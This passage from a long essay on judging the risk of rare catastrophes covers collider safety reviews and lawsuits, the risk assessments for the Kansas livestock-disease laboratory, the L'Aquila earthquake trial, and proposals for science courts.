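The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The first product is 0.000000001 × 0.999, or just under one in a billion. The second is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The reader's total is slightly over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

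An obvious objection is that the reader has guessed the last two numbers, though Ord and colleagues have some evidence for the first. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to leading ones. They also count about 30 steps in the calculation by Dar and colleagues. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent.

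They admit that they have almost nothing to support the other guess, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Yet changing that guess from 1 in 1,000 to one in a million cuts the total from one in a million to two in a billion. A flaw in a safety argument also doesn't necessarily mean that the experiment is more dangerous. In 2005, when the Brookhaven collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than physicists had assumed. But when they corrected the mistake, they put the risk below 1 in a trillion a year, lower than the limit that Dar and colleagues had calculated.

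Ord and colleagues reply that anyone who uses a very low number has to justify it. They add that a reader who thinks their method is 90 per cent likely to be wrong should still raise one in a billion to about one in 10 million, though that figure depends on the same disputed guesses. The formula is more useful for showing how to reduce a risk estimate honestly. Recalculating one in a billion as one in 10 billion achieves nothing if the chance of a mistake is a thousand times larger. A separate argument that would still hold if the first one failed can help a great deal, as the white-dwarf argument did for the claim that black holes evaporate.

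### Why the lawsuits failed

In 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop work on the Large Hadron Collider. They sued the Department of Energy, which had helped pay for it. In *Sancho v. Department of Energy* the judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. The plaintiffs had relied on an environmental law that covers major federal actions, and the judge held that paying less than a tenth of the collider's cost did not make it a major federal action. Suing CERN itself was no easier, because treaties give it immunity from legal process in Switzerland and France. No court decided whether the collider was safe.

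An American court would have had trouble hearing a case about the Brookhaven collider too, even though the collider belonged to the American government. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, explains that people can sue the federal government only where Congress has allowed it. One law lets them claim damages for negligence, but it excludes decisions that officials had discretion to make. It also provides money after the harm, which would be useless if the world had ended, instead of an order to prevent it. Another law lets courts review how agencies make rules and decide cases, but it barely covers experiments that agencies run themselves. Congress passed both laws in 1946, before federal agencies did research on this scale.

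Johnson argues that judges should hear such cases without deferring to the agency. He contrasts the Brookhaven limit of 1 in 10,000 with federal regulation of private companies, where a one-in-a-million chance of a single death is often enough for regulators to act. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Brookhaven figure was a ceiling and the physicists thought the real risk was far lower. But his point about incentives does not depend on the comparison. An agency that wants an experiment to go ahead is badly placed to decide what risk the public should bear, and politicians are unlikely to step in when the danger sounds like science fiction. His other example, NASA's use of plutonium to power spacecraft, is less exotic. Critics say a craft burning up in the atmosphere could cause millions of cancers.

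### Four questions for a judge

A judge who did hear the case would struggle to find a neutral expert. Johnson observes in *The Black Hole Case* that every potential witness has a personal stake, whether a career in physics or a fear of falling into a black hole. Cost-benefit analysis would help little either. With 6.5 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals 6,500 expected deaths, so a judge who accepted almost any probability above zero might have to stop the collider.

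Johnson proposes that the judge examine the experts' reliability instead of deciding the physics. The judge would consider the potential for defective theory, faulty scientific work, credulity and neglect, and bias and influence. In Ord and colleagues' terms, this is a way for a lay person to estimate P(not A).

The Brookhaven review of 1999 does badly on all four. The reviewers could not calculate from basic theory whether strange matter was stable, and they dismissed the risk from black holes using an account of gravity that other physicists were already questioning. They also made the mistake about the Moon, which a judge could have followed once Kent had explained it. The laboratory declared that there was no chance of disaster before the committee reported, and it left the faulty version online for years. Johnson wrote in 2016 that the laboratory had since upgraded the collider and extended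 its programme without a new safety assessment. The reviewers were also open to bias, because the laboratory chose them and the department paying for the collider funded their research.

CERN's 2008 review does much better on theory, because its authors asked what would follow if their theory was wrong. No one has found an error in it as plain as the 500 million years, but the physicist Rainer Plaga disputed the argument about black holes, and Giddings and Mangano answered only some of his points. The review's independence was poor, however. Four of its five authors worked at CERN, including Mangano, who was helping to assess his own research.

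Flaws in a safety review do not show that a collider is dangerous. The Brookhaven review was careless in places, but its conclusion was probably right. Flaws revealed by Johnson's questions are therefore a better reason to order a new review than to ban an experiment. A judge who sent the 1999 report to physicists and risk analysts with no stake in the collider would have delayed the work by some months. Kent wanted such reviews to take place well before an experiment was due to start, when a delay would do the least harm. The American judge Richard Posner preferred to give the task to a specialist review body.

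### Frivolous objections

Every complex project relies on some unfinished theory, contains a few mistakes and employs people who want it to succeed. An objector with a good lawyer could fault almost any such project on Johnson's four grounds, and might stop useful work by inventing a terrible enough outcome. Dar and colleagues noted that someone can always think up a special hypothesis to defeat a safety argument. Their example was strange matter that stops growing when it reaches the mass of the Earth, so that it could destroy planets without visibly harming stars.

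Ord and colleagues faced the related complaint that their reasoning would forbid people to drop a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't end the world. They replied that no plausible mechanism links dropping a pencil to the end of the world, so holding on to it is just as likely to cause disaster, and the risks cancel out. Courts could apply a similar test. Johnson would admit only suits about plausible risks of catastrophic and irreversible harm, and a judge could require the objector to point to a mechanism that qualified scientists had published and taken seriously. Strangelets would pass, since Witten had proposed strange matter and Wilczek had called the production of strangelets a respectable possibility.

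Wagner's record suggests that the filter should apply to arguments, not people. Busza and colleagues thanked him and Kent for correspondence about strangelets that decay before reaching a star, one of the two weaknesses they admitted. Wagner also suggested that a positively charged strangelet could grow by fusing with light atoms. The committee calculated a fusion rate of about 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ per second for one example, which means that it would never happen. A court that judged Wagner instead of his arguments would have either missed his good point or wasted time on his bad one. A judge would have needed a physicist's advice to tell the two apart, so Johnson's method reduces the court's dependence on experts but doesn't end it.

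### The colliders' record

The Brookhaven collider ran for about 25 years. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson in 2012 and have searched for microscopic black holes without finding any. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Black Holes at RHIC?* calls the old concerns "unfounded" and quotes the committee's chairman, Robert Jaffe, as saying there were "no credible mechanisms" for a catastrophe. Craner (2026), in *Take Five for Safety*, repeated the quotation in a talk at the laboratory that February.

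The years without a disaster add little to the case for safety, since there would probably have been none even if the risk were unacceptably high. A strangelet might also take years or decades to do noticeable damage. The measurements are better evidence because they tested assumptions that the safety arguments depended on.

Physicists have since proposed a collider with about seven times the energy of CERN's. While it was still only a proposal, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) repeated the analysis of stable black holes for it in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*. They added ways such black holes might form in space that were missing from earlier papers, and ruled out the electrically charged kind.

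## A livestock-disease laboratory in Kansas and a review required by Congress

When the Department of Homeland Security wanted to build a laboratory for dangerous animal diseases in Manhattan, Kansas, Congress chose who would review the risks and withheld the construction money until the review was finished. Brookhaven's director, by contrast, had picked the physicists who reviewed the safety of his collider. The department's first risk assessment implied a nearly 70 per cent chance that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and cause an infection outside during the laboratory's 50-year life. Its second put the chance of an accidental release at 0.11 per cent. The reviewers trusted neither figure, but the government still built the laboratory.

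### Why the virus stayed on an island

The National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility will replace an ageing laboratory on Plum Island, nearly two miles off Long Island, New York. Its scientists will study animal diseases that do not occur naturally in the United States, above all foot-and-mouth disease. The virus rarely infects people but infects nearly every animal exposed to it, according to GAO's *Biological Research* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors. Governments usually respond to an outbreak by killing every herd that might be infected, and outbreaks also disrupt trade. The United States has not had an outbreak since 1929. The auditors valued the country's livestock sales at $140 billion.

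American law had kept research on the virus off the mainland since 1937. The department argued that containment had improved enough to end that policy, and Canada already worked with the virus on its mainland. But Manhattan is in a major beef-producing region. The site was next to a veterinary college that treated many sick animals, and cattle passed through nearby auction barns on their way to other states. The laboratory would also be able to hold large animals infected with Nipah and Hendra viruses, which can kill people and have no treatment.

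### The condition on the money

The department chose the Kansas site in January 2009. Congress's auditors criticised its analysis of how the virus would spread and what an outbreak would cost, and Congress responded in the department's budget law for 2010. A clause reprinted by the National Academies barred the department from committing money to construction until 30 days after it had submitted a risk assessment for the site, together with a review by the National Academy of Sciences. The academies' research arm, the National Research Council, appointed a committee that could judge whether the assessment was adequate and valid, but could not make its own estimate or give an opinion on the choice of Kansas.

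The committee saw the department's plan before the work began, an advantage Harold Lewis's group did not have with the Reactor Safety Study. The department had intended to focus almost entirely on foot-and-mouth virus spreading through the air. The committee pointed out that in recent escapes from other laboratories, the virus had left in waste or on contaminated objects, and the department added those routes to its assessment.

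### Nearly 70 per cent

In 2010 the department described the risk from the laboratory as "extremely low" compared with the risk that the virus would arrive from somewhere else. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010) rejected this because the department had never estimated the risk from elsewhere. The department had also failed to combine its own figures for the different ways the virus might escape over the laboratory's lifetime. Together, those figures gave a nearly 70 per cent chance of an infection outside the laboratory, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion.

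A yearly chance of about 1 in 42 would produce that result. At that rate, the laboratory would have about a 97.6 per cent chance of getting through one year safely, but only a 30 per cent chance of getting through 50 in a row. As with NASA's figure for the shuttle, an outsider who had the numbers could have done this calculation.

The 70 per cent followed from the department's figures and was not the committee's own estimate. The committee doubted those figures, mostly because they seemed too low. The department had left out the daily washing of animal pens, which would throw virus into the air. It had modelled the spread of an outbreak in only seven states, and assumed that officials could cull between 120 and 720 herds a day. The committee also worried that the design left out backup air filters to save money. It still agreed that the country needed a laboratory of this kind.

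### From 1 in 42 to 1 in 46,000

Congress ordered a new assessment and a second review, and again withheld the construction money. The department published the new assessment in March 2012. It had analysed 142 events that could release the virus and put their combined chance at 0.11 per cent over 50 years, or 1 in 46,000 per year. That is about 1,100 times lower than the yearly rate the first assessment implied.

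Supporters credited changes to the design, according to an Associated Press story in KMAN's *NBAF assessment* (2012). The local radio station's headline gave the risk as .01 per cent, a tenth of the figure in the story. Senator Pat Roberts of Kansas told the Lawrence Journal-World that the assessment confirmed "what we always knew".

The National Research Council committee that reviewed the revision thought better designs might explain some of the fall. In its *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012), it praised the department for adopting standard methods, including the event trees that engineers use for reactors, but concluded that questionable assumptions had made the figure artificially low.

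The breakdown of the new figure shows how much it depended on those assumptions. The department now considered earthquakes and tornadoes about 20 times more likely to release the virus than accidents in daily work, which left daily work with a risk of roughly one in a million per year. Yet the earlier 70 per cent had come from daily work, through contaminated objects and workers without respirators. The estimate for these ordinary accidents had therefore fallen by a factor of more than 20,000, even though a stronger building does little to make its staff more careful.

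Respirators account for part of the difference. Workers without them had contributed about half of the 70 per cent. The department now assumed that everyone handling infected animals would wear a respirator, and that respirators would fail 2.5 per cent of the time. The National Research Council found that the study cited for that rate described respirator use after Hurricane Katrina, when about 75 per cent had failed. Other foot-and-mouth laboratories did not use respirators, and in experiments with a couple of strains, showering and changing clothes had been enough to stop workers spreading the virus. If that is generally true, the 2010 figure for workers without respirators may have been too high.

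For at least one route, the department also assumed, optimistically and with little explanation, that the laboratory's staff would make mistakes several times less often than similarly skilled workers in similar facilities. It assumed too that the liquids used in some routine procedures would contain at least 100 times less virus than is typical. Errors like these compound because the model multiplied its inputs. If three inputs are each ten times too low, the result is a thousand times too low, which is almost the whole gap between the two assessments.

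The National Research Council explained that the department also treated every failure as independent of the others. This understates the risk when failures share a cause, as when a single fire disables several reactor pumps. A careless or poorly trained worker might wear a mask badly, skip the shower and then visit cattle too soon. To use invented figures, if each lapse happens 1 time in 100 but raises the chance of the next to 1 in 5, all three happen together 400 times as often as they would if they were independent.

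The committee thought some of the department's errors exaggerated the danger from earthquakes and tornadoes. For earthquakes, the department had used a kind of slow shaking that matters less to a low building, which made the hazard seem perhaps 20 times too likely. It had also ignored the strength of the planned building. The assessment therefore probably overstated the risk from natural disasters and understated the risk from human mistakes, and nobody could say what the correct total was. The committee called the assessment "an insufficient basis on which to judge the risks".

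### What the review changed and what it left open

The two reviews improved the plans more than they improved the estimate. The National Academies' *Evaluation of Design, Operations, and Response Planning* records that some of the 2012 reviewers inspected the drawings, then 65 per cent complete, and found that the architects had dealt with the design problems raised in 2010. The plans included a hardened zone meant to withstand winds of 228 miles per hour. The reviewers considered the plans sound and warned readers not to assume the building was bad because the risk assessment was bad.

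The department also had not supplied the staff training plans that Congress had asked for. It assumed that better surveillance and emergency plans would exist by 2020, when it expected the laboratory to open, but it did not explain how they would come about. For the viruses most dangerous to people, it had considered only the special risks of working with large animals.

The missing total mattered because legislators could not tell from an unreliable estimate how large the expected loss was. If an outbreak did the damage estimated in 2010, a 70 per cent chance of one would mean an expected loss of about $6 billion to $35 billion, several times the cost of the building. At 0.11 per cent, the expected loss would be only $10 million to $55 million. If the true chance was 100 times the 0.11 per cent estimate, the expected loss would be $1 billion to $5.5 billion, and Congress would have had to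 weigh it seriously against the value of the research.

Greg Baecher, who chaired the 2012 committee, told reporters that whether the laboratory was safe enough to build was a political decision, according to the Kansas City radio station KCUR. He was right that this depends on how much risk people will accept. But Congress had required only that the reviewers finish their work, so their second report met the condition even though it, too, did not find the assessment adequate. Builders broke ground on the site's power plant in 2013 and on the laboratory in 2015. Kansas committed $105 million in matching funds, and the federal government paid most of the rest.

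A stricter law could have withheld the money until the reviewers were satisfied. That would have given control over seven or eight years of work to a committee with no responsibility for the country's defences against animal disease. A hostile committee could also have blocked the laboratory indefinitely. Congress could have avoided both problems by requiring the department to answer each criticism in public before spending anything.

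### A finished building without the virus

The laboratory cost $1.25 billion, and by the summer of 2026 it had not begun the work it was built for. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Suitability of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility's Design* (2026) describes what went wrong. The Department of Homeland Security reported that construction was complete in May 2022, and handed the building to the Department of Agriculture (USDA) in February 2024. The USDA accepted it without a complete commissioning report, the record of tests showing that a building's systems work as intended.

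Outside engineers had already examined those records for the Department of Agriculture. They found no major fault in the design, but counted 5 failures, 117 inconclusive items and 57 missing ones. A contractor later listed 16 serious problems that could make the laboratory fail its official inspection, including faults in the air supply, air pressure and room seals. The 2012 reviewers had warned that any risk assessment would hold only if the laboratory was built and run as the assessment assumed. The inspector general put the cost of repairs, new tests and unusable laboratory space at $78.4 million.

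Only the areas for low and moderate hazards were in use. The department expected approval to work with foot-and-mouth virus and similar agents in spring 2027, and had no date for opening the highest-security rooms. It had stopped research on Plum Island in 2025, though diagnostic work continued there, so the delay itself did harm by holding up research. Salina Post's *Moran responds to negative National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility report* (2026) quotes Senator Jerry Moran of Kansas as saying, "Further delays cannot be tolerated."

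Unlike the reviewers, the inspectors can stop the work, because no laboratory may hold the most dangerous pathogens until the Federal Select Agent Program has checked that its systems function and registered it. But the programme is not wholly separate from the laboratory, because the Department of Agriculture's animal health service runs the programme jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and will also help run the laboratory.

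### When the funder commissions the assessment

The American dispute over experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research, took a different course. In October 2014 the White House suspended funding for some of this work on influenza and two coronaviruses. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits, and a federal board that NIH administered gave advice. NIH lifted the suspension in December 2017. From then on, NIH's parent department reviewed the riskiest proposals that the department's own agencies wanted to fund.

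The Department of Homeland Security had also commissioned its own assessments for Kansas, so the important difference was who checked the work. Congress chose the reviewer for Kansas and controlled the money in the meantime, whereas in the pathogen dispute the executive branch imposed the suspension, arranged the assessment and decided when to lift the suspension. People who distrusted the funder therefore had less reason to be reassured by Gryphon's analysis, though that does not make it wrong.

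In July 2026 the White House took the review away from the funders. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, describes the new policy in detail. Researchers and universities must identify work that might cause serious harm and weigh its risks and benefits before they apply for federal money. The government will set up an independent board, which will then examine any project that might fall under the rules. The policy bans federal funding outright for seven categories of research. Those who break the rules can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. Privately funded research remains outside the policy unless Congress passes a law.

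The board will have more power than the Kansas reviewers had, but its standard is less clear. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, said the policy could be too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all infectious-disease research. Forty projects that the government paused in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. With a ban, officials don't have to estimate a tiny probability, but they still have to decide which experiments it covers, and the scientists affected will find that decision hard to challenge if the wording is vague.

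A separate proposal could improve the estimates themselves. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft biosafety policy that would extend the agency's rules from genetic engineering to biohazards in general. Comments closed on 19 October. Institutions that NIH supports would have to report any confirmed or possible infection acquired in a laboratory, and any incident at the two highest containment levels, according to a comparison by NIH (2026). The Kansas reviewers had complained that the department's rates of human error appeared to be based on neither published research nor experience. With a good national record of laboratory accidents, the next assessors would have less reason to guess.

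## The L'Aquila earthquake: scientists prosecuted over a reassurance

After an earthquake killed 309 people in and around the Italian city of L'Aquila in April 2009, prosecutors charged six scientists and a government official with manslaughter over their doubtful assessment of the risk. In 2012 a court sentenced all seven to six years in prison. Higher courts later acquitted the scientists but not the official.

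### From the first tremors to the earthquake

Small earthquakes began to shake the area in October 2008 and became more frequent in the new year. Seismologists call such a series a *swarm* when no single shock stands out. More than 100 tremors struck in March 2009. Schools often closed, and cracks appeared in buildings, many of them badly built. Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, added to the alarm by predicting earthquakes from measurements of radon gas. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting, a panel of ten scientists from nine countries, later examined his claims. In *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011), it reported at least two false alarms and no evidence that he had given the authorities a valid prediction of the main earthquake.

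On the morning of 30 March, the regional civil protection office announced that it expected no more shocks. A magnitude 4.1 shock struck that afternoon. Guido Bertolaso, who headed the national Civil Protection Department, phoned Daniela Stati, the regional councillor responsible, and told her that her staff must never issue such statements. But he also said he would send the country's best earthquake scientists to L'Aquila "because we want to reassure and calm people". He told her they would say that a hundred magnitude 4 tremors were better than silence, because the tremors released energy and the big one would never come. Imperiale and Vanclay (2019), in *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk*, quote the call from the court's records.

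The Major Risks Commission, which advised the department, met for an hour on the evening of 31 March. Its scientists agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes and that a much larger shock was unlikely. Franco Barberi, the volcanologist who chaired the meeting, said that a big earthquake would hit L'Aquila sooner or later and that the only defence was stronger buildings and better planning. Stati thanked the experts for statements that would allow her to reassure the public.

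Before the meeting, Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, who was not a seismologist, told a local television station that there was no danger. He said that scientists considered the situation favourable because the tremors were steadily discharging energy, and that people would do better to drink a glass of Montepulciano than to worry. Local and national media broadcast this interview instead of the press conference that followed the meeting, and it was the message that most residents heard.

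Shortly before 11 p.m. on 5 April, a tremor of magnitude 3.9 shook the city. People in that part of Italy customarily go outdoors after a strong tremor, and Vincenzo Vittorini discussed doing so with his wife and their terrified nine-year-old daughter. He remembered official statements that each shock made a large one less likely, and persuaded them to stay in. At 3:32 a.m. an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 brought down their apartment building and killed his wife and daughter. The seismologist Thomas Jordan, who chaired the international panel, retells the story in *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, 2013).

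### What seismologists could say about the danger

The claim about energy was wrong. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so a magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases about 2,800 times as much as a magnitude 4 tremor. A hundred magnitude 4 tremors would release less than 4 per cent of the energy of the larger earthquake. Earthquakes also tend to cluster, because each one changes the forces on nearby faults, so a swarm makes a large shock more likely.

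Grandori and Guagenti (2009), in *Prevedere i terremoti*, estimated how much a moderate shock like that of 30 March raises the risk of a violent earthquake. Studies of three other Italian regions and southern California had found that a violent earthquake followed about 2 per cent of such shocks, roughly 100 times the risk in a week chosen at random. Jordan's figures are similar. He thought the swarm might have raised the danger as much as 100-fold, but considered a daily chance above 1 per cent unusual even in such conditions.

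The experts could therefore have told residents both that a large earthquake would probably not come and that the danger was far above normal. According to the minutes, they gave no probabilities. De Bernardinis's interview amounted to what Jordan calls an "anti-alarm", a flat statement that no large earthquake was coming. Officials who said this after 50 such shocks would expect to be right about 49 times, so a bad habit of reassuring people could go unnoticed for decades.

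It is harder to say whether a 2 per cent chance justified any action. One study in 2010 found that the danger before the earthquake had been too low to make evacuating vulnerable buildings worthwhile. *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b-values*, published by Gulia, Tormann and colleagues in 2016, reached the opposite conclusion. They found that larger tremors had become more common relative to small ones, which raised the probability of a major shock in their model by a further factor of 50. But they worked with hindsight, and the experts in 2009 had no such analysis.

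Grandori and Guagenti suggested measures less disruptive than evacuation, including choosing assembly points, preparing to empty the hospitals and advising people to leave damaged houses. They argued that a false alarm would have done almost no extra harm, since residents were already frightened and losing sleep. They could not understand why officials had discouraged the precautions people were taking on their own. In 1920 an earthquake of magnitude 6.4 had killed relatively few people in Garfagnana, in Tuscany, mainly because many had slept outdoors after a shock the day before.

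### What the prosecutors argued

When prosecutors announced the charges in June 2010, scientists around the world assumed that Italy was prosecuting seismologists for failing to predict an earthquake. More than 5,000 signed a petition, and scientific societies wrote to Italy's president. The physicist Steven Shore considered these protests well-meant but misinformed. In *But since the affairs of men rest still uncertain* (Shore, 2012), he notes that the prosecutor opened the trial by saying that everyone knows earthquakes can't be predicted.

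The prosecutors' actual argument went roughly as follows.

1. Italian law gave the department and its advisers a duty to help prevent disasters and prepare for them.
2. The experts assessed the risk too vaguely. They discussed whether a large shock was coming but not how many people lived in buildings that it would destroy.
3. The public therefore received incomplete and contradictory information, which reassured them.
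4. Some people who would otherwise have gone outdoors stayed in because of it, and died.

The last step limited the case to people whose behaviour the reassurance could have changed. Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported that the charges covered 29 of the deaths. Testimony like Vittorini's was therefore essential. In *The L'Aquila Seven* (Alemanno and Lauta, 2014), two legal scholars write that the defendants had to answer for what they knew but did not disclose, and for what leading seismologists should have known.

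The trial still involved a good deal of seismology. Warner Marzocchi, a seismologist at the same national geophysics institute as two of the defendants, complained in *about the L'Aquila trial* that lawyers had argued over forecasting models they did not understand. One scientist who testified had suggested that the swarm could be a clear sign of a coming earthquake, a view most seismologists reject.

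### Seven convictions, then one

Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven defendants on 22 October 2012. He sentenced them to six years, two more than the prosecutor had requested, barred them from public office and ordered them to pay compensation. Physics World reported that he gave his reasons in a 943-page document, in which he blamed the defendants for their "conscious and uncritical" part in Bertolaso's "media operation".

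On 10 November 2014 three appeal judges acquitted the six scientists. Imperiale and Vanclay's comparison of the two judgments shows that the appeal judges disagreed with Billi on almost every important point.

| Question | Trial judge, 2012 | Appeal judges, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| What did the experts have to assess? | The whole risk, including weak buildings and the people in them | The tremors; no regulation defined a proper risk assessment |
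| Was their assessment adequate? | No | Yes, it was scientifically correct |
| Who was responsible for what the public heard? | The experts as well as the department, whose misleading statements they should have corrected | Only the department; nobody had proved that the experts knew it planned a public statement |

Italy's highest court upheld the acquittals on 20 November 2015. It ruled that a general duty of precaution set a goal for the scientists but not a method for reaching it, so a court could ask only whether they had used the best available science. It found that they had. The judges saw no need for the experts to have discussed the weak buildings, because everyone at the meeting had known about them for 20 years.

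De Bernardinis remained guilty because he had misinformed the public. The appeal judges cleared him over 16 of the deaths but upheld his conviction over the other 13, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. They reduced his sentence to two years and suspended it.

The acquittals are easier to defend on scientific grounds than on the claim that the scientists did not know what the meeting was for. Cocco, Cultrera and colleagues (2015), in *The l'Aquila trial*, argue that the reassurance did not come from the experts' meeting, and De Bernardinis gave his interview beforehand. But Stati told the experts directly that she would use their statements to reassure people. Later that evening, Barberi and another defendant, Mauro Dolce, each telephoned Bertolaso to report that the meeting "went as instructed". Imperiale and Vanclay conclude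 that the scientists escaped conviction only because Italian law did not specify how to assess the risk of a disaster. If they are right, punishment could not make up for the lack of a written standard for such assessments.

### What the trial brought to light

The best argument for the prosecution is that it forced the participants to explain in public how they had produced their advice. Nobody had recorded the meeting, and the formal minutes are dated the day of the earthquake. The court reconstructed the discussion from witnesses and documents, and the public learned from the telephone calls that Bertolaso had decided on the message before the experts met.

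Other inquiries did less to hold the experts to account. The government set up the international panel within weeks, but Bertolaso appointed its members and asked them about the science of forecasting, not about anyone's conduct. In their report, the members thank him and Dolce for their encouragement. A bill for a parliamentary inquiry into the Major Risks Commission was still awaiting examination in January 2016, after the final ruling, according to the Senato's *Istituzione di una Commissione parlamentare di inchiesta sul sisma*.

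But an inquiry does not need to threaten anyone with prison. The Rogers Commission, which had no mandate to punish anyone, uncovered the argument over Challenger's seals within weeks. In L'Aquila, more than five years passed between the indictments and the final ruling, and the defendants had good reason to follow their lawyers' advice and say little.

### Whom punishment reaches

After the appeal, the victims' lawyer Attilio Cecchini said the court had made De Bernardinis the only scapegoat, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Terremoto L'Aquila, assolti i membri della Grandi Rischi*. Bertolaso had planned the reassurance, but a separate court acquitted him in 2016. The Italian news agency AGI (2016) reported that prosecutors had twice asked to drop the case against him and that the victims' side had objected each time. Prosecutors and claimants began more than 200 legal inquiries after the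 earthquake, mostly about collapsed buildings rather than expert advice.

Marzocchi objected that the prosecution treated the earthquake as proof that the people who had called it unlikely were wrong. This is a good defence of the scientists but a poor one of De Bernardinis, whose claim about energy would have been false even without an earthquake, though nobody would then have prosecuted him. If experts can be prosecuted only after people have died, about one false reassurance in 50 could be prosecuted when the chance of disaster is 2 per cent. Almost none could be when the chance is one in a million, and after human extinction there would be no court. The threat of prosecution is therefore weakest for the rarest and worst disasters. A court could grant an injunction before a disaster, but the opponents of the colliders failed to get one.

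Italian prosecutors have continued to bring cases after natural disasters. In October 2026 the chief prosecutor in Perugia asked Italy's highest court to overturn the latest judgment over an avalanche that killed 29 people at a hotel in 2017 (Caldi 2026, *Rigopiano*).

### How scientific advice changed

The president of the Major Risks Commission and many of its members resigned immediately after the 2012 verdict. Marzocchi wrote that scientists were now afraid and would want legal protection before making any public statement.

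Complaints of exaggeration soon followed too. On 31 January 2013, after a week of tremors in Garfagnana, local authorities told thousands of people to spend the night in cars or shelters, and no earthquake came. The BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* quotes Franco Gabrielli, the new head of civil protection, calling such alarmism "the poisoned fruit of the L'Aquila sentence". His spokeswoman said that scientists who thought a risk lay between zero and 40 per cent would now say 40 to protect themselves. Officials would then be unable to tell whether a warning was serious or defensive.

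This evidence is suggestive but weak. Gabrielli and his spokeswoman worked for the department whose former deputy head the court had just convicted. The alarm that night grew from one council's tweet, and the president of the geophysics institute blamed poor communication between the levels of government. The authorities had also issued an alert in Garfagnana in 1985, after a shock of magnitude 4.2, and no larger earthquake followed. If about 98 per cent of justified alerts turn out to be false, one false alert does not show that the scientists exaggerated.

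Some of the most useful reforms did not depend on the trial. In October 2009, eight months before the indictments, the international panel published its recommendations in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*. It called for an independent group of experts to interpret forecasts and for probability thresholds to guide officials' decisions. Jordan adds that the public should receive the probabilities in quiet periods as well as in a crisis. By 2014 the geophysics institute was testing routine forecasts for nearly the whole country, KQED reported. Outsiders can score a series of forecasts in a way they can't score a single reassurance.

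Jordan also wanted scientists to supply the probabilities and officials to decide what to do about them. The appeal judges divided the responsibilities in much the same way, and in 2013 the institute's president said that scientists must confine themselves to their results and interpretations. The drawback of a strict division is that each side can assume the other is handling tasks that neither has clearly been assigned. At the meeting on 31 March, nobody asked the regional officials whether L'Aquila had an emergency plan, and Imperiale and Vanclay's interviewees said that it had none.

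Alemanno and Lauta worry that holding experts criminally liable will encourage everyone else to leave such decisions to the experts. Vittorini set aside a local custom that night because he trusted the official assurances.

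## Science courts and citizens' panels

In L'Aquila, lawyers argued over seismology, and they did so only after people had died. Decades earlier, the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz had proposed a *science court* that would avoid both problems. Scientists would judge a factual dispute between other scientists before the government decided what to do. Other reformers wanted ordinary people to take part, so they set up *citizens' panels*, in which lay people question experts and then publish their own judgement.

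### Kantrowitz's proposal

Kantrowitz published the idea in 1967 and revised it in 1975, as Jurs (2010) recounts in *Science Court*. He was dissatisfied with scientific advisory committees, whose members often had settled opinions and seldom had to answer to the public for their advice. By 1976 he and his supporters had worked out roughly this procedure:

1. The parties separate the facts in dispute from the question of what to do. The court may consider how many cancers a dose of radiation would cause, but not how many cancers are an acceptable price for electricity.
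2. Scientists on each side list their factual claims, and each side says which of the other's claims it accepts.
3. The two sides argue about the remaining claims and cross-examine each other.
4. A panel of scientists from neighbouring fields decides which claims the evidence supports and which it cannot settle.
5. The court publishes its findings without recommending a policy.

A science court's findings would have had no legal force and would only have informed whoever called the hearing, according to Banks (1980) in *The Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*.

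Judges from neighbouring scientific fields should be harder to mislead with a smooth performance than Goldman's novices. They can follow more of the argument than lay judges can, and they have less to gain from either side winning. One critic replied that anyone competent to understand the dispute would probably have firm views on it already.

In 1976 President Ford's administration set up a task force, chaired by Kantrowitz, to plan a trial of the court. One member was Allan Mazur, a sociologist who had independently thought of a similar procedure. Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, recalls the September meeting in Leesburg, Virginia, where some 250 scientists, lawyers, officials and reporters discussed the plan. The anthropologist Margaret Mead arrived as its most famous critic and ended up endorsing a trial. By January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had also endorsed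 one. However, Jimmy Carter became president that month, and his science advisers had other priorities. Kantrowitz later said that politicians and scientists had both said they supported the idea but did not want an institution they might be unable to control.

### The Minnesota power line

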